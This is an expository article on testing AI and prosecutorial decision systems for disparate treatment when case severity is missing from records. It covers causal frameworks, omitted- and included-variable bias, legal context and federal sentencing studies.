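# Testing AI decision systems for disparate treatment when case severity is not fully recorded

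## Disparity, disparate treatment and unmeasured case severity

A discrimination audit checks whether a decision-maker treats people differently because of their race, sex, religion or other group membership. The decision-maker may be a prosecutor choosing whom to charge, or a model that picks out benefit claims for investigation or removes posts from a social network. Auditors usually begin with records of past decisions, and often find that one group fares worse. The decision-maker may hold that group to a harsher standard, or the group's cases may have been more serious in ways that the records leave out. Prosecutors' charging decisions are a good example of this problem because a prosecutor, like an automated system, typically decides from a written file about a person whom someone else has already selected.

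An example with invented figures shows how little an auditor can learn from a raw gap in charging rates. Police send a prosecutor's office 1,000 arrests from each of two groups, A and B. Every case is either severe or mild. Prosecutors charge 80% of Group A's severe cases and 40% of its mild ones. Half of Group A's cases are severe, so the office charges 400 severe cases and 200 mild ones, or 60% of the total. The auditor's records include each person's group and the outcome, but not severity. Group B's figures could come from any of three scenarios.

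| World | Severe share of B's cases | B's charge rate, severe | B's charge rate, mild | B's overall charge rate | Treatment of B at equal severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder cases | 25% | 80% | 40% | 50% | Same as A |
| Lenient treatment | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% | Ten points less |
| Hidden harshness | 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% | Ten points more |

In the "milder cases" world, prosecutors apply the same standard to both groups. They charge 200 of Group B's 250 severe cases and 300 of its 750 mild ones. That makes its overall charge rate 50%, below Group A's 60%, only because fewer of its cases are severe. In the "lenient treatment" world, the two groups have identical cases, but prosecutors are more lenient with Group B. The auditor sees the same 60% and 50% rates in both worlds. The "hidden harshness" world is more troubling for an auditor because there is no gap to prompt an audit.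 Prosecutors charge Group B more readily at each level of severity, but its cases are milder overall, so both groups have a 60% charge rate.

A short formula covers all three. Write *s* for the severe share of a group's cases, and *t* for the number of percentage points by which prosecutors charge Group A more often than Group B at the same severity. Severe cases draw charges 40 points more often than mild ones, so

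raw gap (in points) = 40 × (*s* of A − *s* of B) + *t*

The "milder cases" world gives 10 + 0, "lenient treatment" gives 0 + 10, and "hidden harshness" gives 10 − 10. The auditor observes only the sum, and many other pairs of numbers would produce the same one. If 35% of Group B's cases were severe, for example, a ten-point gap would be six points of case mix and four of treatment. The auditor can't even tell whether prosecutors treat Group B more harshly or more leniently than Group A. Suppose the auditor knew Group A's rates exactly, but knew only the 50% total for Group B. If all of Group B's cases were mild, prosecutors would be charging it ten points too often, but if all were severe, they would be charging it thirty points too seldom.

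### The terms

A *disparity* is a difference between groups in how often a decision goes against them, whatever its cause. The 60/50 gap is an example, while there is no disparity in the "hidden harshness" world.

*Disparate treatment* means deciding a case differently because of the person's group. It can be motivated by hostility or by an assumption about the group. For example, a prosecutor who charges members of Group B more readily because he or she assumes they are more likely to reoffend is engaging in disparate treatment, even without any hostility toward them.

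Disparate treatment is hard to measure because nobody can change a person's race and observe the result. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) instead consider the effect of *perceived* race. They imagine an experiment that randomly varies the word "white" or "Black" in the arresting officer's incident report and keeps everything else fixed. The effect of interest is the difference in charging rates between the two versions. They argue that this effect corresponds closely to the legal idea of disparate treatment, though imperfectly, because the law concerns intent and the experiment doesn't identify motive. This is mostly an advantage for software audits, since an auditor can measure how a group label affects a model's output without settling whether a model can have motives.

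*Disparate impact* is an unjustified group difference that a rule or practice produces, regardless of intent. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required either a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional disparate treatment. The "milder cases" world contains a disparity, but if severity is a proper ground for charging, that disparity is justified, and the world contains neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact.

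Two cases are *similarly situated* when they are alike in every respect that may legitimately affect the decision. In the invented example, a severe case from Group A and a severe case from Group B are similarly situated. Two cases that match on every field in a database may still not be similarly situated, because the database may omit a relevant factor.

The information most often missing from the auditor's records is some part of *case severity*, which here means both how serious the conduct is and how strong the evidence of it is, so far as these may properly affect the decision. The term covers both because a prosecutor may reasonably drop a grave accusation that rests on one unreliable witness and pursue a lesser one caught on video. For a prosecutor, severity includes injuries, weapons, the quantity of a drug, what the witnesses said and whether the victim will testify. For a model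 that flags benefit claims, it would include the size and duration of the mismatch between declared and actual income, and any letter from the claimant that explains it. For a moderation model, it would include the wording of a post, the image attached to it, the person it is aimed at, and the earlier messages that show whether the writer is making a threat or quoting one to condemn it. *Unmeasured severity* is whatever part of case severity is missing from the auditor's records.

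People disagree about which factors "may properly affect" a decision. Prior arrests are a conventional ground for treating a case as more serious, but if police arrest one group more readily, its members will have longer records for the same behaviour. An auditor who counts prior arrests as severity will find less disparate treatment by the prosecutor than one who doesn't. No statistical method can settle which auditor is right, so an auditor has to decide whether to count prior arrests before comparing the groups. Policing may also affect the overall mix of cases. Group B's cases might be milder because its members' conduct was milder, or because officers arrest them on slighter grounds. Gaebler and colleagues allow for the second possibility and treat the arrest and the charge as separate decisions made by different people, so a prosecutor can be even-handed with a caseload that biased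 policing produced.

### The legal setting in the United States

The requirement to compare similarly situated people has a well-known source in criminal law, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges alleged that prosecutors had selected them because they were Black, and asked for discovery (access to the government's files) or dismissal. According to Quimbee's case brief, *United States v. Armstrong*, their main exhibit was a "study" listing 24 defendants prosecuted for drug offences in 1991, all of them Black. The government objected that nothing showed it had failed to prosecute anyone who was not Black. The trial court ordered discovery anyway, and dismissed the case when the government refused to comply. The Supreme Court sided with the government. According to Stojanovic's *Constitutional Law* (1997), it held that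 a defendant who wants discovery on such a claim must first offer evidence tending to show different treatment of similarly situated individuals. The rule is reasonable to the extent that a list of charged members of one group contains no comparison. But it is hard for defendants to meet, because people whom prosecutors could have charged and didn't leave few public traces, and the best evidence about them is in the files the defendant is asking to see.

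Armstrong brought a constitutional claim, and constitutional claims of unequal treatment require proof of a discriminatory purpose. Several civil rights statutes have also covered disparate impact, but the federal government has been pulling back from disparate-impact liability since April 2025. Executive Order 14281, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), directed all agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed. For lending, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, provides that the federal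 credit discrimination statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims. In housing, HUD (2026) has proposed removing its regulations on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts.

The most far-reaching argument concerns employment law. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines are unconstitutional. On their reading, disparate impact is a device for detecting intentional discrimination, and the law reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of it. The opinion doesn't change Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, which still contains the three-step test Congress added in 1991. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer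 shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private suits and state-law claims also survive. In September 2026, the NFHA (2026), a fair housing organisation, reported that fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

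In practice, this makes proof of disparate treatment more important for auditors. A challenger who could rely on disparate impact had to tie a gap to a practice, and the employer then had to justify the practice. Where federal agencies no longer bring that kind of claim, a gap is mainly a clue to how the decision-maker treated people, and the obvious reply is that the groups' cases were different. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would have plaintiffs show, from the first pleading onward, that the challenged practice caused the disparity and that external factors did not, so they would have to rule out unmeasured severity.

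### Two ways to look for disparate treatment

In one approach, the *adjusted comparison*, a researcher takes a large set of real decisions, matches cases on their recorded features or controls for those features by regression, and measures the gap that remains between groups. Gaebler and colleagues call this benchmark analysis, list examples from lending, hiring, health care and policing, and apply it to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. Its strength is that the decisions are real, but it is vulnerable to *omitted-variable bias*, the error that arises when a missing factor affects the decision and differs between the groups. For example, they describe a prosecutor who reads witness statements that the analyst never receives, where such statements are more common in white people's cases. The adjusted comparison measures disparate treatment only under a condition they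 call subset ignorability, which rules out hidden imbalances of this kind.

Recording only part of case severity doesn't remove the problem, and it can make a misleading result look more credible. In the "milder cases" world, where treatment is equal, the auditor might also have a field showing whether the suspect had a weapon. If half of the severe cases in each group involve a weapon and none of the mild ones do, prosecutors charge 80% of the weapon cases in both groups, as expected under equal treatment. Among the rest, Group A has 250 severe cases and 500 mild ones, and prosecutors charge 400 of the 750, or 53%. Group B has 125 severe cases and 750 mild ones, and they charge 400 of the 875, or 46%. The auditor has controlled for a relevant fact and still finds a gap of more than seven points across most of the caseload, all of it due to severity that the weapon field doesn't capture.

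The other approach is a *vignette experiment*, in which researchers write the case descriptions themselves and randomly assign the group signal. The signal can be a name, a dialect or an explicit label, and this literature calls any of these a *cue*. Because the same text is used for both groups, their cases cannot differ systematically in severity, and decision-makers see nothing about a case that the researchers don't. In the invented office, a large enough experiment with one severe and one mild vignette would find no effect in the "milder cases" world and ten-point effects with opposite signs in the other two. It would therefore detect the "hidden harshness" that doesn't show in the raw figures. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the idea in 2004 by varying the names on job applications, and researchers have since given randomised case files to working prosecutors. These experiments are less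 realistic than studies of actual decisions. A survey respondent who knows that no one will go to jail may decide differently from a prosecutor with a full caseload. A name may suggest social class as well as race. An effect measured on two invented files also may not match the effect across the thousands of cases that an office handles in a year.

Auditing an automated system avoids some of that loss, because the auditor can often run the deployed model on a real case and change only the group signal. This *attribute-swap test* compares the two decisions using only the information preserved in the logs. If a claimant's letter of explanation never reached the model, both versions of the case will lack it.

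## What must be true for a comparison of similar cases to measure disparate treatment

An adjusted comparison uses records of past decisions to estimate what an experiment would have found on the same cases. Gaebler and colleagues work out when records can support such an estimate, using a model of a prosecutor's office in which race may affect both arrests and charges.

### Two decisions and two perceptions of race

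A police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor later decides whether to charge that person. In the model, *D* is the race the officer perceives on the street, and *Z* is the race the prosecutor perceives from the file. *M* is 1 if the officer makes an arrest and 0 if not. *Y* is 1 if the prosecutor files charges. *X* stands for the other recorded features of the case, such as the alleged offence and the person's criminal history.

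In real data *D* and *Z* will almost always match, but they are still different. Someone could change the word for race in the incident report after the arrest and before the prosecutor reads it, which would change *Z* but not *D*, the arrest or the rest of the file.

For each arrested person, the model contains two possible decisions. Y(b) is the decision the prosecutor would make on perceiving the person as Black, and Y(w) is the decision the same prosecutor would make on perceiving the person as white. The quantity to estimate is

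E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

where E means "the average of" and the part after the bar restricts the average to people whom officers arrested. A value of 0.05 would mean that describing every arrestee as Black would produce a charging rate five percentage points higher than describing every arrestee as white. Because it is an average, it can hide effects that cancel out. If prosecutors were harsher on Black people in drug cases and equally more lenient in theft cases, it could be zero.

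The records never contain both Y(b) and Y(w) for the same person. If the prosecutor perceived someone as Black, the records contain Y(b), and the analyst has to estimate Y(w) from the decisions prosecutors made about similar people they perceived as white.

### Subset ignorability and overlap

*Subset ignorability* is the condition that makes those other people suitable stand-ins. In symbols, it is

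Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Take all the arrestees who share the same recorded features. Under subset ignorability, learning which race the prosecutor perceived would tell you nothing about how the prosecutor would decide each case if the file said "Black", or if it said "white". The matched cases don't have to be identical. A missing detail does no harm if prosecutors ignore it, or if they weigh it heavily but it is equally common in both groups' matched cases.

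*Overlap* requires every combination of recorded features in the data to occur in both groups:

Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0

If police arrested only Black people for some offence, there would be no white cases to compare with those arrests. An analyst can see this in the data and drop the unmatched cases, but the result then applies only to the cases that remain. Subset ignorability is harder to check because it concerns hypothetical decisions, so the same data can't confirm it.

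With both conditions in place, the calculation is simple. The analyst sorts the arrests into cells with the same recorded features, finds the difference in charging rates between Black and white people in each cell, and averages the differences, weighting each cell by its share of all arrests. Suppose 60% of arrestees have a prior conviction, and prosecutors charge 70% of the Black people and 60% of the white people among them. Among the other 40%, the rates are 35% and 30%. The estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or eight points. Statisticians call this the stratified difference in means, and its general form is

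Σₓ Pr(X = x | M = 1) × {E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]}

The proof that this equals E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1] follows the same steps. Within a cell, the analyst wants the average of Y(b) over everyone, including people the prosecutor perceived as white. Under subset ignorability, that average equals the average of Y(b) among people the prosecutor perceived as Black. Overlap guarantees that the cell contains such people, and their Y(b) is the recorded decision. The same reasoning gives the average of Y(w). Weighting the differences between the two averages by cell size then gives the average difference over all arrestees.

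In practice, meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Recording more about each case makes subset ignorability more plausible, but it also splits the data into smaller cells, many of which may contain only one group. Analysts therefore usually replace the cells with a regression, which assumes a pattern for how features affect charging and fits it to the whole dataset. This makes the estimate less variable, but it doesn't supply facts missing from the records.

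An estimate can be right even when subset ignorability fails. Gaebler and colleagues construct a population, half Black and half white, in which the prosecutor charges every Black person whose file lists them as Black and no Black person whose file lists them as white. White people have a 50% chance of being charged under either label. The true average effect of the label is 50 percentage points, and the observed gap in charging rates is also 50 points because the errors cancel. An auditor with only the records could not know that they cancel.

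### A simulation with one document missing

Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they had set the true amount of disparate treatment themselves. Each dataset contains 100,000 people whom police encounter, 30% of them Black. Of the white people, 30% have a past drug conviction and officers see 30% taking part in a drug deal. For Black people, the figures are 40% and 20%. Officers are more likely to arrest people they see dealing, and more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who behaves the same way. After an arrest, they write a report, which is an unreliable record of whether the person was dealing. For the same behaviour, officers are ten percentage points more likely to report dealing if the person is Black. The prosecutor doesn't see the behaviour and decides based on the person's criminal record, the report and the person's race.

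The researchers generated 10,000 datasets for each of 25 settings, which combined five levels of racial bias in arrests with five levels in charging. They estimated disparate treatment in charging with and without the officer's report. With the report, the estimates centred on the true value at every level of bias in arrests, and the 95% confidence intervals contained that value 94% to 96% of the time. Without the report, the intervals contained it only 1% to 30% of the time.

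The error was smaller than those figures suggest, and its size can be calculated from the published parameters. In the setting with the least bias in both decisions, perceiving a person as Black raises the chance of a charge by 20 percentage points. About 58% of white arrestees and 50% of Black arrestees have an incriminating report, which also raises the chance of a charge by 20 points. Leaving the report out therefore lowers the estimated effect by 20% of that eight-point gap, or about 1.6 points. An auditor would find an effect of 18.4 points instead of 20 and would probably draw the same conclusion. The intervals miss the true effect so often because each dataset has about 24,000 arrests, so the margin of error is only about 1.2 points. A larger dataset would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the truth. An error of this size is much more serious when the real effect is small,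 and the gaps that the same researchers estimate in a real county's charging data are all under three points.

Comparing cases without the report understated discrimination because officers had arrested Black people on weaker evidence. In the setting above, they had seen 63% of the white arrestees dealing but only 33% of the Black arrestees. An even-handed prosecutor would therefore have charged Black arrestees somewhat less often than white arrestees with the same criminal record. The simulated prosecutor treated Black arrestees more harshly, but the weaker evidence in their reports offset a little of that harshness in the charging rates.

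The error can also go the other way. If officers in this setting had seen 40% of Black people dealing instead of 20%, about 64% of Black arrestees would have incriminating reports, and leaving the reports out would overstate discrimination by about 1.3 points. In both versions, the error equals the missing factor's effect on charging multiplied by the difference between the groups in how common the factor is. An auditor therefore can't call an estimate conservative without some evidence about which group's cases are more serious in the respects that the records leave out.

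### Records that police have already selected

Another objection concerns how people enter the records. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police data cover only people whom officers chose to stop. If officers stop white people only on strong suspicion but stop Black people on weaker suspicion too, the white people in the data will tend to pose a greater threat than the Black people. An analyst who compares how much force officers used against each group will then underestimate bias against minorities, and may even find an apparent bias against white people. Knox and colleagues argue that adding control variables often cannot fix this, even if the analyst only wants to know about people whom police stopped. Many standard corrections are also unavailable because they need data on people whom officers saw but did not stop.

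Knox, Lowe and Mummolo applied the argument to the economist Roland Fryer's 2019 study of police force in New York City. An analysis that assumes no racial bias in stops would conclude that racial bias led police to handcuff about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians between 2003 and 2013. They estimate about 56,000. They also raise the estimated discriminatory share of uses of force against these groups from 10% to 39%. Both of their estimates depend on the proportion of stops of minority civilians that were racially discriminatory, which the records don't contain and which they took from earlier research. Their later *Corrigendum* concerns the value of this proportion used for one of the article's tables. The figures are probably best taken as evidence that the distortion could be large.

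Gaebler and colleagues reply that the objection conflates the officer's perception of race with the prosecutor's. The officer's perception may affect who enters the data, but the prosecutor's comes after the arrest and the report and cannot have influenced either. Biased arrests may leave the Black and white cases unequal, as they do in the simulation, but this is an ordinary problem of omitted variables. An analyst who has data on everything that influenced the prosecutor's decision can solve it without knowing why officers made the arrests. Knox and colleagues' conditions would also make the comparison valid, but they include assumptions about what led to the arrests, which an analyst with only the prosecutor's files has little basis for making.

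This reply is convincing for charging, where two people make the two decisions at different times. It is much weaker for the use of force, which Knox and colleagues study. An officer who stops someone and then uses force has usually perceived the person's race before either decision, and it is hard to imagine changing that perception halfway through. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but suggest that a separate second perception is sometimes possible even with one officer, for example when the officer glimpses a driver's skin tone from a distance and then reads a name typical of another group on the driver's licence. Such cases are unusual. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which decisions the argument covers, and researchers who study charging can accept the criticism of policing studies without giving up their own method.

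The reply also narrows what the estimate means. The estimate takes every arrest as given, including arrests of Black people whom the officer would have let go if he or she had perceived them as white. It therefore ignores the possibility that those people would never have faced a prosecutor at all. The *total effect* takes that possibility into account:

E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

M(b) and M(w) are the arrest decisions the officer would make under each perception, and the average covers everyone the officer encountered. This quantity combines bias in arrests with bias in charging, and analysts generally can't estimate it from arrest records alone. Even the total effect depends on the starting point the analyst chooses. Starting when an officer stops someone leaves out bias in the choice of whom to stop, and starting earlier, when the officer notices someone, still leaves out the decision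 to patrol that neighbourhood.

The estimate also excludes bias in the case file itself. If a police officer leaves out a fact that would clear a Black suspect, and the prosecutor relies on the report just as they would for a white suspect, the estimate of disparate treatment by the prosecutor is zero. That is correct for the prosecutor, but it doesn't show whether the criminal justice system as a whole treated the suspect fairly.

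### Adjusting for too much

Controlling for everything on file to guard against missing factors can hide discrimination. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem *included-variable bias*. An extreme example is a study of sex discrimination that controls for the pitch of a person's voice. Pitch is so closely tied to sex that the adjustment would remove much of the effect the study was meant to measure.

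Less obvious controls can do the same, such as the high-school diploma that the employer required in *Griggs*. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues model this case in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. In their model, only employees with diplomas can be promoted, and their chance of promotion rises evenly from 0% to 100% with experience. White and Black employees have the same experience, but 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas. An analyst who controls for both experience and diplomas finds no racial gap. One who controls only for experience finds that Black employees are 20 percentage points less likely to be promoted. Both calculations are correct, but the first shows that the employer applied its rule equally, while the second measures the harm done by an unjustified rule.

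The right controls depend on whether the analyst is looking for disparate treatment or disparate impact. But even an analyst looking for disparate treatment can't safely control for everything. Lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) note in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that an analysis which controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, even though lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

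Their alternative, *risk-adjusted regression*, controls for features only to the extent that they predict something the decision-maker has a legitimate reason to care about. They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. After a stop, an officer could frisk the person, meaning pat down the outer clothing, on suspicion of a weapon. The method has three steps:

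1. Use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. The model learns from people whom officers frisked, since only their results are known.
2. Compare frisk rates between racial groups among people with the same estimated chance.
3. Test how far the results would move if officers had also reacted to a relevant fact that they didn't record.

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the results as odds ratios relative to white people, where 1 means no difference. The odds of a frisk are the number of people frisked divided by the number not frisked.

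| Adjustment | Black people's odds of a frisk, relative to white people | Hispanic people's odds of a frisk, relative to white people |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded features | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Adjusting for every control shrank the disparity, while adjusting for risk alone made it larger than the raw figure. It grew because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons. An estimated 2.7% of them were, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped, so differences in risk would have justified frisking white people more often. The regression with every control also adjusted for features such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded at different rates for different races but which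 only weakly predicted whether someone had a weapon.

For the third step, Jung and colleagues supposed that an unrecorded fact tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. To judge whether tripling the odds was a strict enough test, they built synthetic data with known answers and then deleted 20 recorded variables about the circumstances of each stop. Allowing for a factor of that strength covered the error the deletions caused.

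However, the larger number, from risk-adjusted regression, measures disparate impact and is not a better estimate of disparate treatment. In the synthetic data, race had no direct influence on frisks, yet the true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, because officers responded to features that were poor guides to risk and were more common among minorities. The regression with every control correctly found almost no disparate treatment there, but in real data it could still miss some if officers claimed to see "furtive movements" more readily in Black people.

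The method is also harder to apply to charging decisions than to frisks. A frisk is meant to find a weapon, and the officer soon learns whether there was one. A prosecutor has several purposes, including punishment, public safety and the interests of the victim. Conviction is an imperfect measure of whether a charge was justified, because it also depends on the court, the defence lawyer and any plea bargain. For charging decisions, the analyst usually has to justify each control individually.

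### Whether race can vary on its own

All of these calculations assume that it makes sense to change a person's race, or the perception of it, and hold the rest of the case fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it doesn't. She accepts that researchers who can't change a person's race can change names or descriptions instead, but her objection concerns what race is. On the view she defends, slavery, colonisation, segregation and other institutions created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Race then shapes how others interpret a person's clothes, gestures and history, so it isn't a label attached to an otherwise complete person. On this view, two people whose files differ only in race may not be alike in the ways that matter.

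She also concludes that calling an act discriminatory condemns it as well as describes it, and that an average difference in outcomes can't settle whether the condemnation is right. Settling that requires an account of what the racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of how people should treat one another given those meanings.

Gaebler and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking about perceived race at a single decision. We can imagine changing one word in a report without imagining that the arrested person had lived a different life. Knox and colleagues instead imagine replacing the civilian in a police encounter with someone of another race, who may also differ in skin tone, dialect and clothing, while the place, time and criminal activity stay the same. Either change can have a well-defined effect, but the two effects needn't be equal.

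Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that the perception of race can't be isolated so neatly. A prosecutor who reads that a suspect is Black may also form beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. The paper cites experiments in which names typical of Black Americans led people to make assumptions about both. A researcher must decide whether those beliefs are part of perceiving race. If they are, a study that removes their influence removes part of the effect it set out to measure. A researcher who removes it anyway must be relying on a judgement about which beliefs a prosecutor may fairly act on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject statistical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend these assumptions instead of presenting the choice of controls as a technical matter.

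The objection weakens researchers' description of the measurement more than the measurement itself. Whatever race is, researchers can change the word for it in a file and measure whether the charging rate changes. If prosecutors read the same gesture as threatening only when the file says "Black", the measured change includes that effect. But choosing *X* does involve a moral judgement, as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* and the use of neighbourhood in redlining show, and the analyst still has to make that judgement even if subset ignorability holds.

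The measured effect of race may also depend on how much information the file contains. Suppose a report does not mention whether a suspect has a criminal record. A prosecutor who reads "Black" may assume that there is one and charge more readily, which is disparate treatment. If the report states that the suspect has no record, there is less room for that assumption, and changing the stated race may have a smaller effect. An estimate from an office whose files contain little information may therefore be a poor guide to how the same prosecutors would behave with fuller files.

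## Studies of charging records, and how much hidden severity they could withstand

Charging records can't confirm subset ignorability, so a study's conclusions depend on how well it measures severity and how much unmeasured severity could change the result. In US federal cases, Black men face harsher charges than white men with the same arrest offence and similar criminal histories. But similar comparisons in San Francisco and in a large, unnamed US county show little sign that prosecutors treat Black arrestees more harshly.

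### Severity measures that prosecutors have shaped

Studies of federal sentencing usually measure severity by the *presumptive sentence*, which is the sentence that federal guidelines recommend given the crime of conviction, the facts the court accepts and the person's criminal record. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that prosecutors help determine it. Prosecutors choose the charges, negotiate the guilty plea and often agree with the defence on which facts to put before the judge. If they treat two groups differently at any of these steps, controlling for the presumptive sentence removes that difference from the estimated disparity.

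Prosecutors have discretion over gun charges, for example. A federal statute adds at least five years to the sentence of someone who carries a firearm during certain crimes, to be served after the other sentence ends. Suppose police find a gun in the car a man used to get to a burglary. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, explain that the prosecutor must then decide whether the burglary counts as a crime of violence and whether the man "carried" the gun in relation to it. A lenient prosecutor can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

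Suppose, with invented figures, that police arrest 100 Black men and 100 white men in this same situation. Prosecutors file the gun charge against 60 of the Black men and 40 of the white men. Everyone who faces the gun charge gets eight years, and everyone else gets three. The Black men's sentences average six years and the white men's average five. An analyst who compares men with the same arrest will find this one-year gap, but it disappears if the analyst compares only men with the same charges.

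A severity measure that depends on prosecutors' decisions can also make a gap hard to interpret. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that Black men's federal sentences were 19.5% longer than white men's between December 2007 and September 2011, after controlling for the presumptive sentence and other factors. Starr and Rehavi point out that prosecutors might have been harsher on white defendants and raised their presumptive sentences by 19.5%, in which case judges were only cancelling out the difference. If prosecutors had instead raised Black defendants' presumptive sentences by 30%, the total gap between people who had done the same thing would be about 55%.

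The best measure of severity is therefore one that exists before the decision-maker acts. An auditor of a fraud-detection model would make the same mistake by controlling for a risk score that the model produced.

### Federal cases from arrest to sentence

Rehavi and Starr linked the records of four federal agencies to follow 36,659 men, 16,143 Black and 20,516 white, from arrest to sentence. All were U.S. citizens whose cases reached federal prosecutors in the 2006 to 2008 fiscal years. Their main analysis covers violent, property, weapons and regulatory offences. To measure severity, they used the offence recorded at arrest, which they sorted into 134 types. Starting from arrests also avoids the further selection in sentencing data, which include only people who were convicted.

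The average sentence was 65 months for Black men and 38 months for white men, counting people who avoided prison as zero months. But their cases also differed. Weapons offences made up 56% of Black men's arrests and 34% of white men's, and 20% of Black men were in the lowest criminal history category, compared with 45% of white men. Rehavi and Starr tested how much of the gap these differences could explain by estimating the gap in median sentences while holding more and more factors constant.

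| Factors held constant | Black–white gap in log sentence length, at the median |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Arrest offence, and whether the investigation had several targets | 0.34 |
| The above and criminal history | 0.13 |
| The above and age, education and federal district | 0.09 |

A log gap of 0.72 means that Black men's sentences were about twice as long, and a gap of 0.09 means they were about 9% longer. Recorded differences between cases therefore explain most of the raw gap. The last reduction comes mainly from controlling for the federal district, because Black arrestees are concentrated in districts that sentence everyone more severely. Rehavi and Starr acknowledge that the racial make-up of a district's arrestees might itself affect how punitive the district is. The 9% figure would leave out any such effect.

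The gap in charging was larger. Prosecutors initially filed a charge with a *mandatory minimum*, a prison term that the judge can't go below, against 7.5% of white arrestees and an estimated 12.4% of comparable Black arrestees. The odds of facing such a charge were therefore 1.75 times as high for Black arrestees. Adding these charges to the controls cuts the unexplained sentence gap at the median from 0.087 to 0.043.

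Even that probably understates the importance of mandatory minimums. Rehavi and Starr had to infer them from the sections of the criminal code listed in court records, and when a section was ambiguous they assumed there was none. Their method found a minimum among the final charges in 7.5% of cases, but the true figure was 14.7%. With the Sentencing Commission's more reliable data on final charges, the remaining gap falls to 0.031, not statistically distinguishable from zero. This traces the gap to prosecutors' choice of charges, but doesn't establish why they chose differently.

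The gap is also specific to the type of charge. Federal prosecutors file some charge in about 98% of these cases, and they are very slightly less likely to do so when the arrestee is Black, so a researcher who looked only at whether they filed charges would have found no sign of harsher treatment of Black arrestees. There is also no unexplained racial gap in whether people go to prison at all.

### What arrest offences leave out

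Rehavi and Starr call the arrest offence an imperfect proxy for what a person did. Two men with the same offence code may have stolen very different amounts, or one may have led a conspiracy that the other barely joined. The arrest codes also omit drug quantity, which is one reason the main analysis excludes drug cases. When they included drug and child pornography cases, the gap at the median rose to 0.127, but they warn that the larger figure could reflect poorer measurement of severity.

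They tested the main estimate in several ways. Criminal history was missing for about 10% of the men, mostly because courts never convicted them. The researchers filled each gap with the record of a randomly chosen man of the same race, arrest offence, age group and marital status. They then tried the most extreme alternatives they could construct.

| Check | Gap in log sentence length, at the median |
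|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.087 |
| Give every Black man with a missing record the worst criminal history, and every such white man the best | 0.052 |
| Do the reverse | 0.112 |
| Leave out cases in which an indictment came before the arrest | 0.088 |
| Use the original, more detailed offence codes | 0.087 |
| Add details from the police description of the offence | 0.061, compared with 0.058 in the same cases without them |
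| Add whether the court appointed the defence lawyer, a sign of poverty | 0.138, compared with 0.137 in the same cases without it |

The check on police descriptions is the most useful for judging hidden severity, because it adds information that the offence codes might have missed. The researchers recorded whether each description mentioned guns, other weapons, drugs, child victims, police victims, conspiracy or racketeering. At least one of these aggravating factors appeared in the descriptions for 60% of Black men and 43% of white men. If the offence codes had missed this difference, accounting for these factors should have shrunk the racial gap, but the gap barely changed. The check is still fairly coarse, because a description that mentions a gun might refer to one locked in a car or one pointed at a cashier.

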